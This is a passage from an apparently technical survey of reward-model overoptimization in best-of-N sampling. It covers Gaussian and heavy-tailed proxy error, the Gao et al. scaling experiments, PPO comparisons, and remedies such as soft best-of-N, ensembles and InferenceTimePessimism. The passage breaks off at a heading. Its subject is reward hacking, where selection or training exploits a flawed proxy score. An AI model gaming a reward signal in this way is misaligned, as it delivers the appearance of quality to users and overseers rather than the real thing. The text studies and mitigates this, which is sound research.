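Suppose a response's true quality $V$ and the reward model's error $X$ are independent Gaussians, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy reward $U = V + X$ then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The largest of 64 standard Gaussian draws averages 2.34, so the response that best-of-64 selects has an average proxy reward of $1.41 \times 2.34 \approx 3.3$.

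Quality and error have the same distribution and count equally in the score, so on average each contributes half of the winner's score. The winner's true quality averages 1.7. A perfect scorer would pick a response with an average quality of 2.34, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that no method of choosing among the 64 can do better than that on average.

Gao and colleagues prove the general rule for Gaussian quality and error. If both average zero and have variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$, a response with score $u$ has expected quality

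$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\, u.$$

The fraction is always positive, so a higher score always means higher expected quality. Noise of this kind only slows the gain. When quality and noise have equal variance, best-of-N needs about 1,300 samples to reach the quality it would reach with 64 samples and a perfect scorer.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that adjusts each estimate for its likely error. Here the correction halves every score, so the winner's score matches its expected quality. But halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-N still picks the same response.

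Accepting any response that scores above a fixed threshold introduces a similar bias. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a proposed change that lowers performance by one unit, measured with a standard error of one unit. The change looks like an improvement 16% of the time. When it does, the measurement is too high by 1.53 units on average.

### Errors that reverse the gain

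*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect proxy need not make anything worse, because an error that is the same for every response does not change the ranking. The damage depends on which responses have the errors.

Suppose a reward model scores the quality of rain poems exactly, except that one poem in a thousand contains a feature that earns it ten extra points regardless of quality. A batch of 64 contains at least one such poem 6% of the time, and a batch of 1,000 does 63% of the time. Best-of-N then picks a poem with the feature, and if the batch has only one, that poem is on average no better than a random one. The table compares this reward model with the noisy one above.

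| $N$ | Proxy reward, Gaussian error | True quality, Gaussian error | True quality, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 3,000 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

With rare large errors, true quality peaks at about 2.3 near $N = 130$ and then falls by more than half. It recovers at very large $N$ because the batch then contains many overrated poems, which the reward model ranks correctly relative to each other. The next section covers a theorem under which the true reward changes direction at most once as $N$ grows, but the theorem's assumptions exclude cases like this one.

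Average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a reward model scores the responses that a search will select. By the usual measures, the reward model with rare errors is much better than the one with Gaussian error. It puts about one pair of poems in a thousand in the wrong order, while the other gets a quarter of pairs wrong. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves a similar point about choosing a treatment level. A straight-line model fits the data closely but fails in a short stretch at the top of the range, where it predicts the best outcome and the real outcome is zero.

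*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) bounds how far selection can magnify a proxy's error. If the proxy's root-mean-square error on ordinary responses is $\varepsilon$, the average error after steering is at most $\varepsilon$ times a factor that depends on how unevenly the steering reweights responses. For best-of-N, the factor is $N/\sqrt{2N-1}$, which is 5.7 at $N = 64$ and 22 at $N = 1{,}000$. In the poem example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.32, so the bound at $N = 1{,}000$ is 7.1, and the actual average error is 6.3.

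### Heavy-tailed errors

The recovery at a million samples depends on every overrated poem getting the same ten points. If larger errors keep turning up as $N$ grows, quality may never recover. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $x$. Gaussian distributions have light tails, while distributions of financial returns often have heavy ones.

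The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that when the sum of two similar Gaussian variables is very large, each usually contributes about half, whereas a very large sum of two similar heavy-tailed variables usually comes almost entirely from one of them. If errors have heavy tails and quality does not, an extreme score is almost all error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) turn this into theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They keep only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, then raise the threshold, which is close to what best-of-N does as $N$ grows. If error and quality are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of the surviving responses returns to the reference model's average, the same as taking one sample.

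They also prove that a KL penalty offers little protection against such errors. Suppose that the probability of a reward above $x$ is $x^{-3}$ for any $x$ above 1. The reference model's reward then exceeds 1,000 once in a billion responses. A policy whose reward exceeds 1,000 once in a thousand responses has an average reward about 1.5 higher, but diverges from the reference model by only 0.013 nats. A policy whose reward exceeds a million once in a million responses gets the same gain with a divergence of only 0.00003 nats. A policy can thus get a large proxy reward with almost no divergence and no increase in true quality.

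If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality eventually grows without bound as optimisation increases, provided that quality has no upper limit. However, the poem example shows that quality can fall a long way before it recovers.

To see which case applies to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by Meta's Llama 7B-chat. Most score distributions looked roughly Gaussian, and none gave clear evidence of a heavy tail. The researchers also searched directly for very high-scoring token sequences. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would move 13 nats from the reference model and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. Heavy tails don't seem to be the usual problem with open reward models, though the study tested only two and could not search every sequence.

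### A 6B reward model in place of people

Most work on this question starts from a 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues. Human labels at every level of optimisation would have cost too much, so the researchers used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote the responses in most of the experiments.

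One riddle from the experiment, about what is full of holes but still holds water, shows the problem. Best-of-10 selected "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected an answer about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score (0.90) but a lower gold score (−0.34). At $N = 30{,}000$, the selected answer was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model makes mistakes too, and the experiment cannot measure how far its scores are from what people want.

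Averaged over many prompts, the curves were smooth. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method and each proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-N up to $N = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the result well. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails for very small changes.

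Setting each derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-N, $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, so

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{BoN}} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0$, so

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

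Best-of-N loses its whole gain at twice the distance at which the gain peaks, or four times the KL divergence. Under the other formula, this happens at $e$ times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence.

Small changes in $\beta$ greatly change the $N$ at which best-of-N peaks. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, a divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. Halving $\beta$ moves the peak to 25 nats, or about 200 billion samples, far more than anyone would draw.

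Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so their gold reward peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score. A larger language model didn't exploit the proxy any faster. When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter model with a 6-billion-parameter one, the gold reward started higher and rose less, but peaked at almost the same divergence.

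### How reinforcement learning compared

Gao and colleagues trained the same models with PPO against the same proxies. PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, and the gold reward began to fall at a higher divergence. Best-of-N's divergence grows only with the logarithm of $N$. Each PPO step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, and its divergence from the initial policy grew roughly as the square of the number of steps.

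At the same KL divergence, best-of-N is further along its curve than PPO. A comparison at a few nats may favour best-of-N because PPO has hardly begun to improve, while a comparison at a larger divergence may favour PPO because best-of-N is already past its peak. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, although it gave clean and consistent trends within a single method.

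Plotting gold reward against proxy reward, which both methods directly increase, made the curves for PPO and best-of-N look much more alike. PPO at first needed a higher proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher than best-of-N's. On this evidence, best-of-N is not inherently safer against a flawed reward, although the comparison covers one family of models and mostly default PPO settings.

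Most of these PPO runs had no KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, where the gold reward was about the same as an unpenalised run's at that divergence, so stopping the unpenalised run early would have had the same effect. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

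### Why the gold reward fell

Independent Gaussian error cannot explain the decline, because under the rule above the gold reward would have kept rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

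Kwa and colleagues reach a similar view. The open reward models they tested had light tails, so they think the decline came from dependence between error and quality, meaning that responses the proxy badly overrates tend to have features people dislike. They allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than these open ones.

Mathematics problems make this dependence easier to measure, because a program can sort the answers into right and wrong. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both groups have Gaussian scores, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ for correct and wrong answers. The top score in each group grows roughly as $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log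 N}$. The means decide the contest at small $N$, and the standard deviations decide it at large $N$. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. The two top scores draw level at about

$$N^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

Suppose right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones and have a standard deviation of 1. $N^\star$ is about 7 if wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, and about 3,000 if it is 1.25. The formula is a rough guide to when a larger $N$ starts to give worse answers, and the best $N$ may be somewhat different.

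Yano and colleagues tested this on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, mostly in mathematics with some programming, with 10,000 responses per pair. They scored the responses with six reward models that ranked near the top of a public benchmark. In 71% of cases, right answers had a higher average score but wrong answers had a larger variance. If scores are Gaussian, this combination eventually causes a decline.

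With a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, overall accuracy rose from 31.5% at $N = 32$ to 34.3% at $N = 8{,}192$, but accuracy on the problems where overoptimization occurred fell from 19.0% to 5.7%. With an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, overall accuracy rose from 33.5% to 39.5%, while accuracy on the affected problems fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. Average accuracy can therefore rise even when accuracy on some prompts falls steeply. The figures at the largest $N$ call for some caution because each simulated batch drew on more than half of the stored responses, and one or two overrated wrong answers could decide the result for a problem.

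### How much optimisation the data will support

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, responses have independent Gaussian rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all responses are possible answers to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no policy can gain more than

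$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The $K$ part is the square-root ceiling from the previous section. The other part comes from counting the responses compared. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and they give no information about the rest. Even someone who knew which of those $2pM$ responses was best could expect a gain of only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$.

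Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons achieves nearly $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{M})\}}$. The set contains every pair from a group of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which uses all $M$ comparisons and, without labelling errors, reveals the group's full ranking. For large $M$ and $K$, the two bounds differ by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{2}$.

Their experiment repeats Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. The gold standard was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, increasing the total by adding new prompts with 300 comparisons each. To test them, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached at any $N$.

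For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for a straight line in $M$. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve fitted almost as well for the larger proxies, and for an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweights samples towards the tilted distribution. It fitted slightly worse when random labelling errors reversed about a third of the preferences.

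The results clearly show diminishing returns, but the evidence for the square root is less firm. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation, and its fit did not differ significantly from that of the square root. $\log M$ only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, so the two curves have nearly the same shape over that range. The square root fit better for the larger proxies when the labels had no errors. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, 500 times as much data would raise it by about 40%.

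The law also affects how large $N$ should be. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the divergence in step with $\log(pM)$, because a smaller divergence wastes information in the data and a larger one risks overoptimization. Since best-of-N's divergence is about $\log N - 1$, this means raising $N$ in proportion to $M$. The weaker bound, which they show a policy can reach, supports raising $N$ only in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$. Ten times as many comparisons would therefore justify making $N$ three to ten times as large.

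Developers cannot calculate the starting value from the law, because $p$ is an idealised quantity that nobody can estimate from a dataset. Aouad and colleagues located each peak by scoring thousands of responses with the gold model. A developer whose true reward is human judgement would have to collect new human ratings at several values of $N$, or change the selection rule so that the choice of $N$ matters less.

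## Can the selection rule be changed so that more samples do no harm?

The simplest remedy for overoptimization is to keep best-of-N and choose a better value of $N$. Suppose a response to some prompt is good if its proxy score falls between the 50th and 99th percentiles of the reference model's output, and worthless otherwise. The reward model then misjudges only the responses it scores in the top 1%. Best-of-N returns a good response with probability $0.99^N - 0.5^N$, which is 49% for one sample, 93% for six, 53% for 64 and 37% for 100. If these probabilities were known, the best choice would be six samples.

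### Finding the turning point

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe each response by its proxy percentile $u$. They present a theorem that if the true reward is bounded, its average under best-of-N either moves in one direction as $N$ grows or reverses direction exactly once.

As the number of samples grows, the average true reward can follow four patterns, depending on how the true reward changes with the percentile at the two ends of the range. If it rises at both ends, more samples always help, and if it falls at both ends, they always hurt. If it rises at the bottom and falls at the top, the average improves and then declines, which is called reward hacking. In the reverse case, called "reward grokking", the average declines before it improves.

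The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose responses are good between percentiles 0 and 50 and again between 90 and 99. The chance of getting a good response is 59% at $N = 1$, 37% at $N = 3$ and 71% at $N = 25$, then falls towards zero, so the curve changes direction twice. The proof applies a result about fixed functions of the percentile to a function that changes with $N$.

The conclusion does hold if the true reward changes direction at most once as the percentile rises. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves this for a true reward with a single peak. It also warns that an average over many prompts can change direction several times even if each prompt's curve has one peak, for example when easy prompts peak early and hard ones late. The rain poems with rare ten-point errors do not meet the condition, because their quality rises with the percentile, drops where the overrated poems begin,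 and then rises again among them.

HedgeTune, the algorithm that Khalaf and colleagues propose, looks for the peak in data. It needs a set of responses with both proxy scores and true scores, which might come from a judge too expensive for everyday use. After converting the proxy scores to percentiles, it solves

$$\int_0^1 r_{\text{true}}(u)\,(1 + N \ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0.$$

The factor multiplying the true reward is the rate at which the probability at percentile $u$ changes as $N$ grows. It is positive when $u$ is above $e^{-1/N}$, which is the 94th percentile for $N = 16$, and negative below. At the peak, the true reward gained above that percentile equals the true reward lost below it. In the opening example, the peak is at $N = 6.2$, which rounds to 6.

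### One true score per prompt

HedgeTune requires a true score for every response it uses. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only one true score per prompt. Best-of-N makes a response at percentile $u$ about $N u^{N-1}$ times as likely as the reference model does, so multiplying each true score by this ratio and averaging gives an estimate of how well best-of-N would do. The percentiles come from extra samples without true scores, so the method needs no token probabilities.

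At large $N$ this average is noisy because a few responses near the top receive nearly all the weight. To reduce the noise, the researchers predict the true reward of best-of-N's winners with another model, and use the weighted true scores only to correct the predictions. The estimate remains unbiased even if the predictions are poor.

They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with $N$ up to 256. With a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model from the OpenAssistant project, the selected answer's proxy score kept rising with $N$, while accuracy peaked and then fell. Compared with a single sample, best-of-256 was 4.2 percentage points more accurate for Gemma 2 2B, 0.5 points less accurate for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.5 points less accurate for Qwen3.5 4B. For Qwen, no $N$ above 1 improved accuracy. A newer reward model from Skywork raised Gemma's accuracy by 23.7 points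 at $N = 256$.

Choosing the $N$ with the highest estimated accuracy is risky when the estimates are noisy. For Qwen with the OpenAssistant scorer, this rule gave lower accuracy than a single sample in 73% of repeated trials. Schweisthal and colleagues also propose a cautious rule, which leaves $N$ at 1 unless a lower confidence bound on the improvement is above zero. It lowered accuracy in 14% of trials and cut the average loss from 0.8 points to 0.2. But the cautious rule also reduces the gain when the scorer is good. For Gemma with the Skywork model, the average gain fell from 22.9 points to 20.6.

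The method also needs many labels. At $N = 256$, the 3,973 true scores gave only about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones. The guarantee that the cautious rule seldom does harm holds in the limit of many labels, and 14% is well above the 5% it was designed for.

Some methods choose $N$ without using true scores. Yano and colleagues derive a criterion that estimates the risk of drawing too many samples from the proxy scores alone. It assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers form separate groups, and they say that cases where wrong answers score higher on average need further work. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) presents an algorithm that sets $N$ separately for each prompt. It fits a curve to the upper half of the scores so far and estimates whether another sample would bring enough benefit to justify the extra computation. This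 can save computation, but the algorithm measures the benefit in proxy reward, so it cannot detect overoptimization.

### Choosing at random among the samples

Soft best-of-N, the softened rule mentioned earlier, picks one of the $N$ samples at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $\lambda$ corresponds to $1/\beta$ in the tilted distribution. With three responses scoring 1, 2 and 3 and $\lambda = 1$, it picks the best 67% of the time, the middle one 24% and the worst 9%. At $\lambda = 0$ every response is equally likely, so the rule is equivalent to taking one sample from the reference model. As $\lambda$ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N.

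Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* that the KL divergence between this rule's output and the tilted distribution is at most a constant divided by $N$. With $\lambda$ fixed, more samples therefore bring the output closer to a fixed distribution instead of pushing it towards ever higher scores. In the opening example, with percentiles as scores and $\lambda = 8$, the chance of a good response settles at about 90% as $N$ grows, whereas under ordinary best-of-N it falls to zero. But $\lambda$ still needs to be about right, since at $\lambda = 100$ the chance settles at only 37%.

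Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduce, makes the number of samples random instead. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many samples. The extra samples all fall below percentile $u$ with probability $e^{-\mu(1-u)}$, so the winner's percentile has density

$$(1 + \mu u)\,e^{-\mu(1-u)}.$$

This is close to an exponential function of $u$, which is the shape of the tilted distribution when the percentile is the reward. At the same average percentile, best-of-Poisson has a KL divergence at most 0.007 nats above the tilted distribution's, and it needs only $\mu + 1$ samples on average. But the improvement over best-of-N is small, because best-of-N already comes within about a percentage point of the highest possible win rate for its KL divergence. Raising $\mu$ too far also causes overoptimization, as with $N$.

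Khalaf and colleagues tested these rules on 60,000 responses to a single summarisation prompt. They made the proxy agree with the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. When this reversal affected the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-N with the best $\lambda$ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N for $N$ above roughly 50.

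They also trained proxies with 44 million parameters on the preferences of a larger gold reward model. A well-chosen $\lambda$ let soft best-of-N reach the peak true reward without the later decline. When a proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout, the best choice was $\lambda = 0$, which means no steering.

### Marking down doubtful responses

Another approach changes the scores but still returns the top-scoring response. Regularised best-of-N adds a bonus for responses close to what the reference model usually writes. One version picks the response with the highest value of $r(x,y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. This version requires log-probabilities, which many commercial interfaces do not supply. It also tends to favour short responses, because each additional token lowers a response's probability.

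*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2025) avoids log-probabilities by comparing the samples with one another. Its rule converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and adds to its reward $\beta$ times its average similarity to the rest of the batch. The rule outperformed ordinary best-of-N on two preference datasets. A possible drawback for creative work is that a rain poem unlike the other fifteen gets a smaller bonus whether it exploits the reward model or is simply original.

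An ensemble of several reward models estimates uncertainty from how much their scores disagree. Suppose five models score one poem 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.0, and a second poem 5.5, 4.9, 1.0, 5.2 and 4.4. The second poem has the higher average, 4.2 against 3.0. Ranking poems by their lowest score favors the first, 2.9 against 1.0. Subtracting half the variance from the average also favors the first, 3.00 against 2.85.

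*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) tested both rules with five reward models trained on the same data from different random starting points. The set-up followed Gao and colleagues, with a 1.4-billion-parameter language model writing the responses. Some runs reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. Under best-of-N, the rules nearly eliminated overoptimization and improved performance by up to 70% over a single reward model. In the 70% case, performance with the single model may already have been past its peak, so a developer who had tuned $N$ well should expect a smaller gain.

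Ensembles cannot detect errors that all their members share. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that reward models in an ensemble often make similar mistakes, so ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. Ensembles whose members differed from the start of pretraining worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but they took far more compute to train.

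*From Curiosity to Caution* replaces the ensemble with a network trained to predict certain features of typical responses. Large prediction errors suggest that a response is unfamiliar, so the method lowers its score. The paper proves that the method improves on best-of-N in a simplified setting, which it presents as an aid to intuition rather than a realistic model of language.

### The case against best-of-N

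Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much average true reward an imperfect scorer must cost. They compare each method with a target policy $\pi^*$ and measure the scorer's error by $\varepsilon^2$, its mean squared error on responses from the reference model. Their *coverage coefficient* measures how well the reference model covers the target:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

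This is the average, over the target's responses, of how many times more likely each one is under the target than under the reference model. If the target is the reference model, $C = 1$. If the target returns only good responses, in their usual proportions, and the reference model writes good responses one time in a hundred, $C = 100$. The average can stay small even when one response has a very large ratio. For example, if a target raises one response's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand and leaves the rest almost unchanged, the largest ratio is 1,000, but $C$ is only about 2.

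Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall in average true reward smaller than $\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. For best-of-N, with rewards between 0 and 1 and leaving out constants and logarithms, their upper bound on the shortfall is

$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N \varepsilon^2}.$$

As $N$ grows, the loss from poor coverage falls and the loss from scoring errors rises, as in the win-rate bound given earlier. At the best $N$, the bound is of order $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. With $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 0.1, at $N = 100$, while $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ is about 0.03. For any $N$, there are cases in which best-of-N loses about as much as the bound allows, so a better proof alone would not close this gap.

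Huang and colleagues trace the problem to $N$ doing two jobs. It determines how widely the method searches and how far it trusts the score. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses a separate setting $\beta$ for trust. It penalises the $\chi^2$ divergence, which is half the average squared difference between 1 and the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Squaring makes large ratios expensive, and large ratios are what allow rare scoring errors to dominate the output. The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by

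$$w(y) = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is now a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to one. The weight is zero below the threshold and rises in a straight line above it, whereas the weight in the KL-tilted distribution rises exponentially. To sample from this policy, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Draw and score $N$ responses.
2. Find the threshold $\lambda$ at which the average weight over the batch is 1.
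3. Go through a second batch and accept each response with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight.
4. Return the first accepted response, or one extra unfiltered sample if the batch produces none.

With percentiles as scores and $\beta = 1/8$, the threshold is the median and the largest weight is 4. A response at the 75th percentile has a weight of 2, so the algorithm accepts it half the time. In the opening example, the chance of a good response approaches 96% as $N$ grows.

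With the ideal $\beta$, the shortfall is at most of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which matches the limit for any method. For $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this takes about 300 samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. More samples do not weaken the guarantee, but the true reward can still fall if it starts above the guaranteed level. Linear weights also reduce the number of samples needed. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the same accept-or-reject procedure may need about 22,000 samples ($e^{10}$) for the KL-tilted distribution, but only a small multiple of ten for the linearly weighted one.

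Huang and colleagues tested the methods on GSM8K, MATH (a harder set of mathematics problems), and mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. They drew 20,000 responses per prompt and compared the methods at a budget of 8,192. For Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N was 5.6% less accurate than a single sample, while InferenceTimePessimism was 0.9% more accurate. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N was 13.1% more accurate than a single sample and InferenceTimePessimism was 12.4% more accurate.

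Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers chose the best $\beta$ for it but kept $N$ at 8,192 for best-of-N. The results show that the method is safer when someone draws too many samples, but they give little reason to prefer it to best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$.

### The case for best-of-N

Sriraman and Block found that a well-tuned best-of-N has nearly the best possible guarantee on the true win rate. They agree with the earlier paper that it deteriorates when $N$ is too large, and they propose a simple change. Their rule draws $N$ responses and returns one at random from the top $N/M$, rounded up, where $M$ is a chosen number. With $M = 16$ and $N = 1{,}600$, it picks at random from the hundred highest-scoring responses. If $N$ is no larger than $M$, the rule is ordinary best-of-N.

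As $N$ grows, the output approaches a random response from the top $1/M$ of the reference model's distribution, which is the same policy as sampling until a response passes a fixed threshold. No response then becomes more than $M$ times as likely, however many samples the method draws. The shortfall in true win rate is at most a constant times

$$\sum_y \big(\pi^*(y) - M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)_+ \;+\; M\varepsilon_{\text{pair}} \;+\; \frac{1}{N},$$

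where $\varepsilon_{\text{pair}}$ is the proxy's pairwise error. Only the last term depends on $N$, and it shrinks. In the opening example, $M = 2$ gives a good response 98% of the time in the limit, although that example suits the rule unusually well because the good responses fill almost exactly the top half.

Sriraman and Block also show that InferenceTimePessimism can do arbitrarily worse than this rule on win rate, even with the best $\beta$. Their paper is purely theoretical, so we don't yet know how the rule performs with real reward models. They expect most people to keep using ordinary best-of-N when they don't need protection against a large $N$.

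### Why both can be right

The two results are compatible because Huang and colleagues' worst cases rely on rare responses that affect average reward far more than win rate. For example, suppose one in a hundred of the target policy's responses scores 100 points and the rest score between 0 and 1. A method that matches the target except for those rare responses loses about a point of average reward, more than all the other responses contribute together, but at most one percentage point of win rate.

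The papers also make different assumptions about the reward model's accuracy. Neither a small squared error nor a small pairwise error (the fraction of response pairs ranked in the wrong order) implies the other. If every learned score is exactly twice the true reward, the squared error may be large, but every pair is in the right order and best-of-N picks the right response. If instead the true rewards all lie within 0.01 of one another and the reward model adds or subtracts 0.02 at random, the squared error is 0.0004, but about a quarter of the pairs are in the wrong order. Sriraman and Block also prove that a small pairwise error cannot by itself guarantee a good average reward.

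For answers that are either right or wrong, the disagreement mostly disappears. Win rate and average reward then differ only by a constant factor. If the target policy returns only correct answers, in their usual proportions, its largest ratio also equals its average ratio $C$. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is close to optimal here, and suggest that this is why their mathematics experiments showed so little difference.

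Win rate usually suits conversation and creative writing better, while average reward suits tasks where the size of a mistake matters. But a reward model trained only on comparisons may not measure those sizes well, so the squared-error assumption is hardest to justify in some of the cases where average reward matters most.

### What each remedy requires

The table lists what each method needs beyond samples and a single set of proxy scores.

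| Method | Additional requirement | Setting to choose | Effect of raising $N$ with that setting fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N tuned by HedgeTune | True scores for all responses in a test set | $N$ | Can lower true reward past the peak |
| Best-of-N tuned from sparse labels | One true score per prompt and extra samples | $N$ | Can lower true reward past the peak |
| Soft best-of-N | None | $\lambda$ | Output approaches the tilted distribution |
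| Best-of-Poisson | None | $\mu$, which sets the average $N$ | Can lower true reward past the peak |
| Regularised best-of-N | Log-probabilities or a measure of similarity | $\beta$ | No general guarantee |
| Reward-model ensemble | Several reward models | Penalty for disagreement, unless using the lowest score | Can lower true reward if the models share errors |
| InferenceTimePessimism | A known maximum score | $\beta$ | Guarantee on average reward does not weaken |
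| Random choice from the top $N/M$ | None | $M$ | Guarantee on win rate does not weaken |

Huang and colleagues' general framework allows a method to look up log-probabilities, but InferenceTimePessimism does not use them, so it can run on a model that returns only text. Soft best-of-N and random choice from the top $N/M$ can also run on such a model.

With these three methods, a large $N$ is safe only if another setting is chosen well. The ideal $\beta$ for InferenceTimePessimism is about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, and a developer without true scores knows neither $\varepsilon$ nor $C$. The right $M$ likewise depends on the proxy's pairwise error. The developer therefore still needs a modest set of human ratings or checked answers to choose the setting, but can then increase $N$ without collecting new ratings for each value.

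## What does best-of-N cost, and can the cost be trained away?

Best-of-N moves the compute for steering from training to inference. PPO takes a lot of compute once, during training, and the trained model then answers each query with a single generation. Best-of-N needs no setup beyond the reward model, which PPO needs too, but every query takes $N$ generations and $N$ calls to the reward model.

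### Counting the cost

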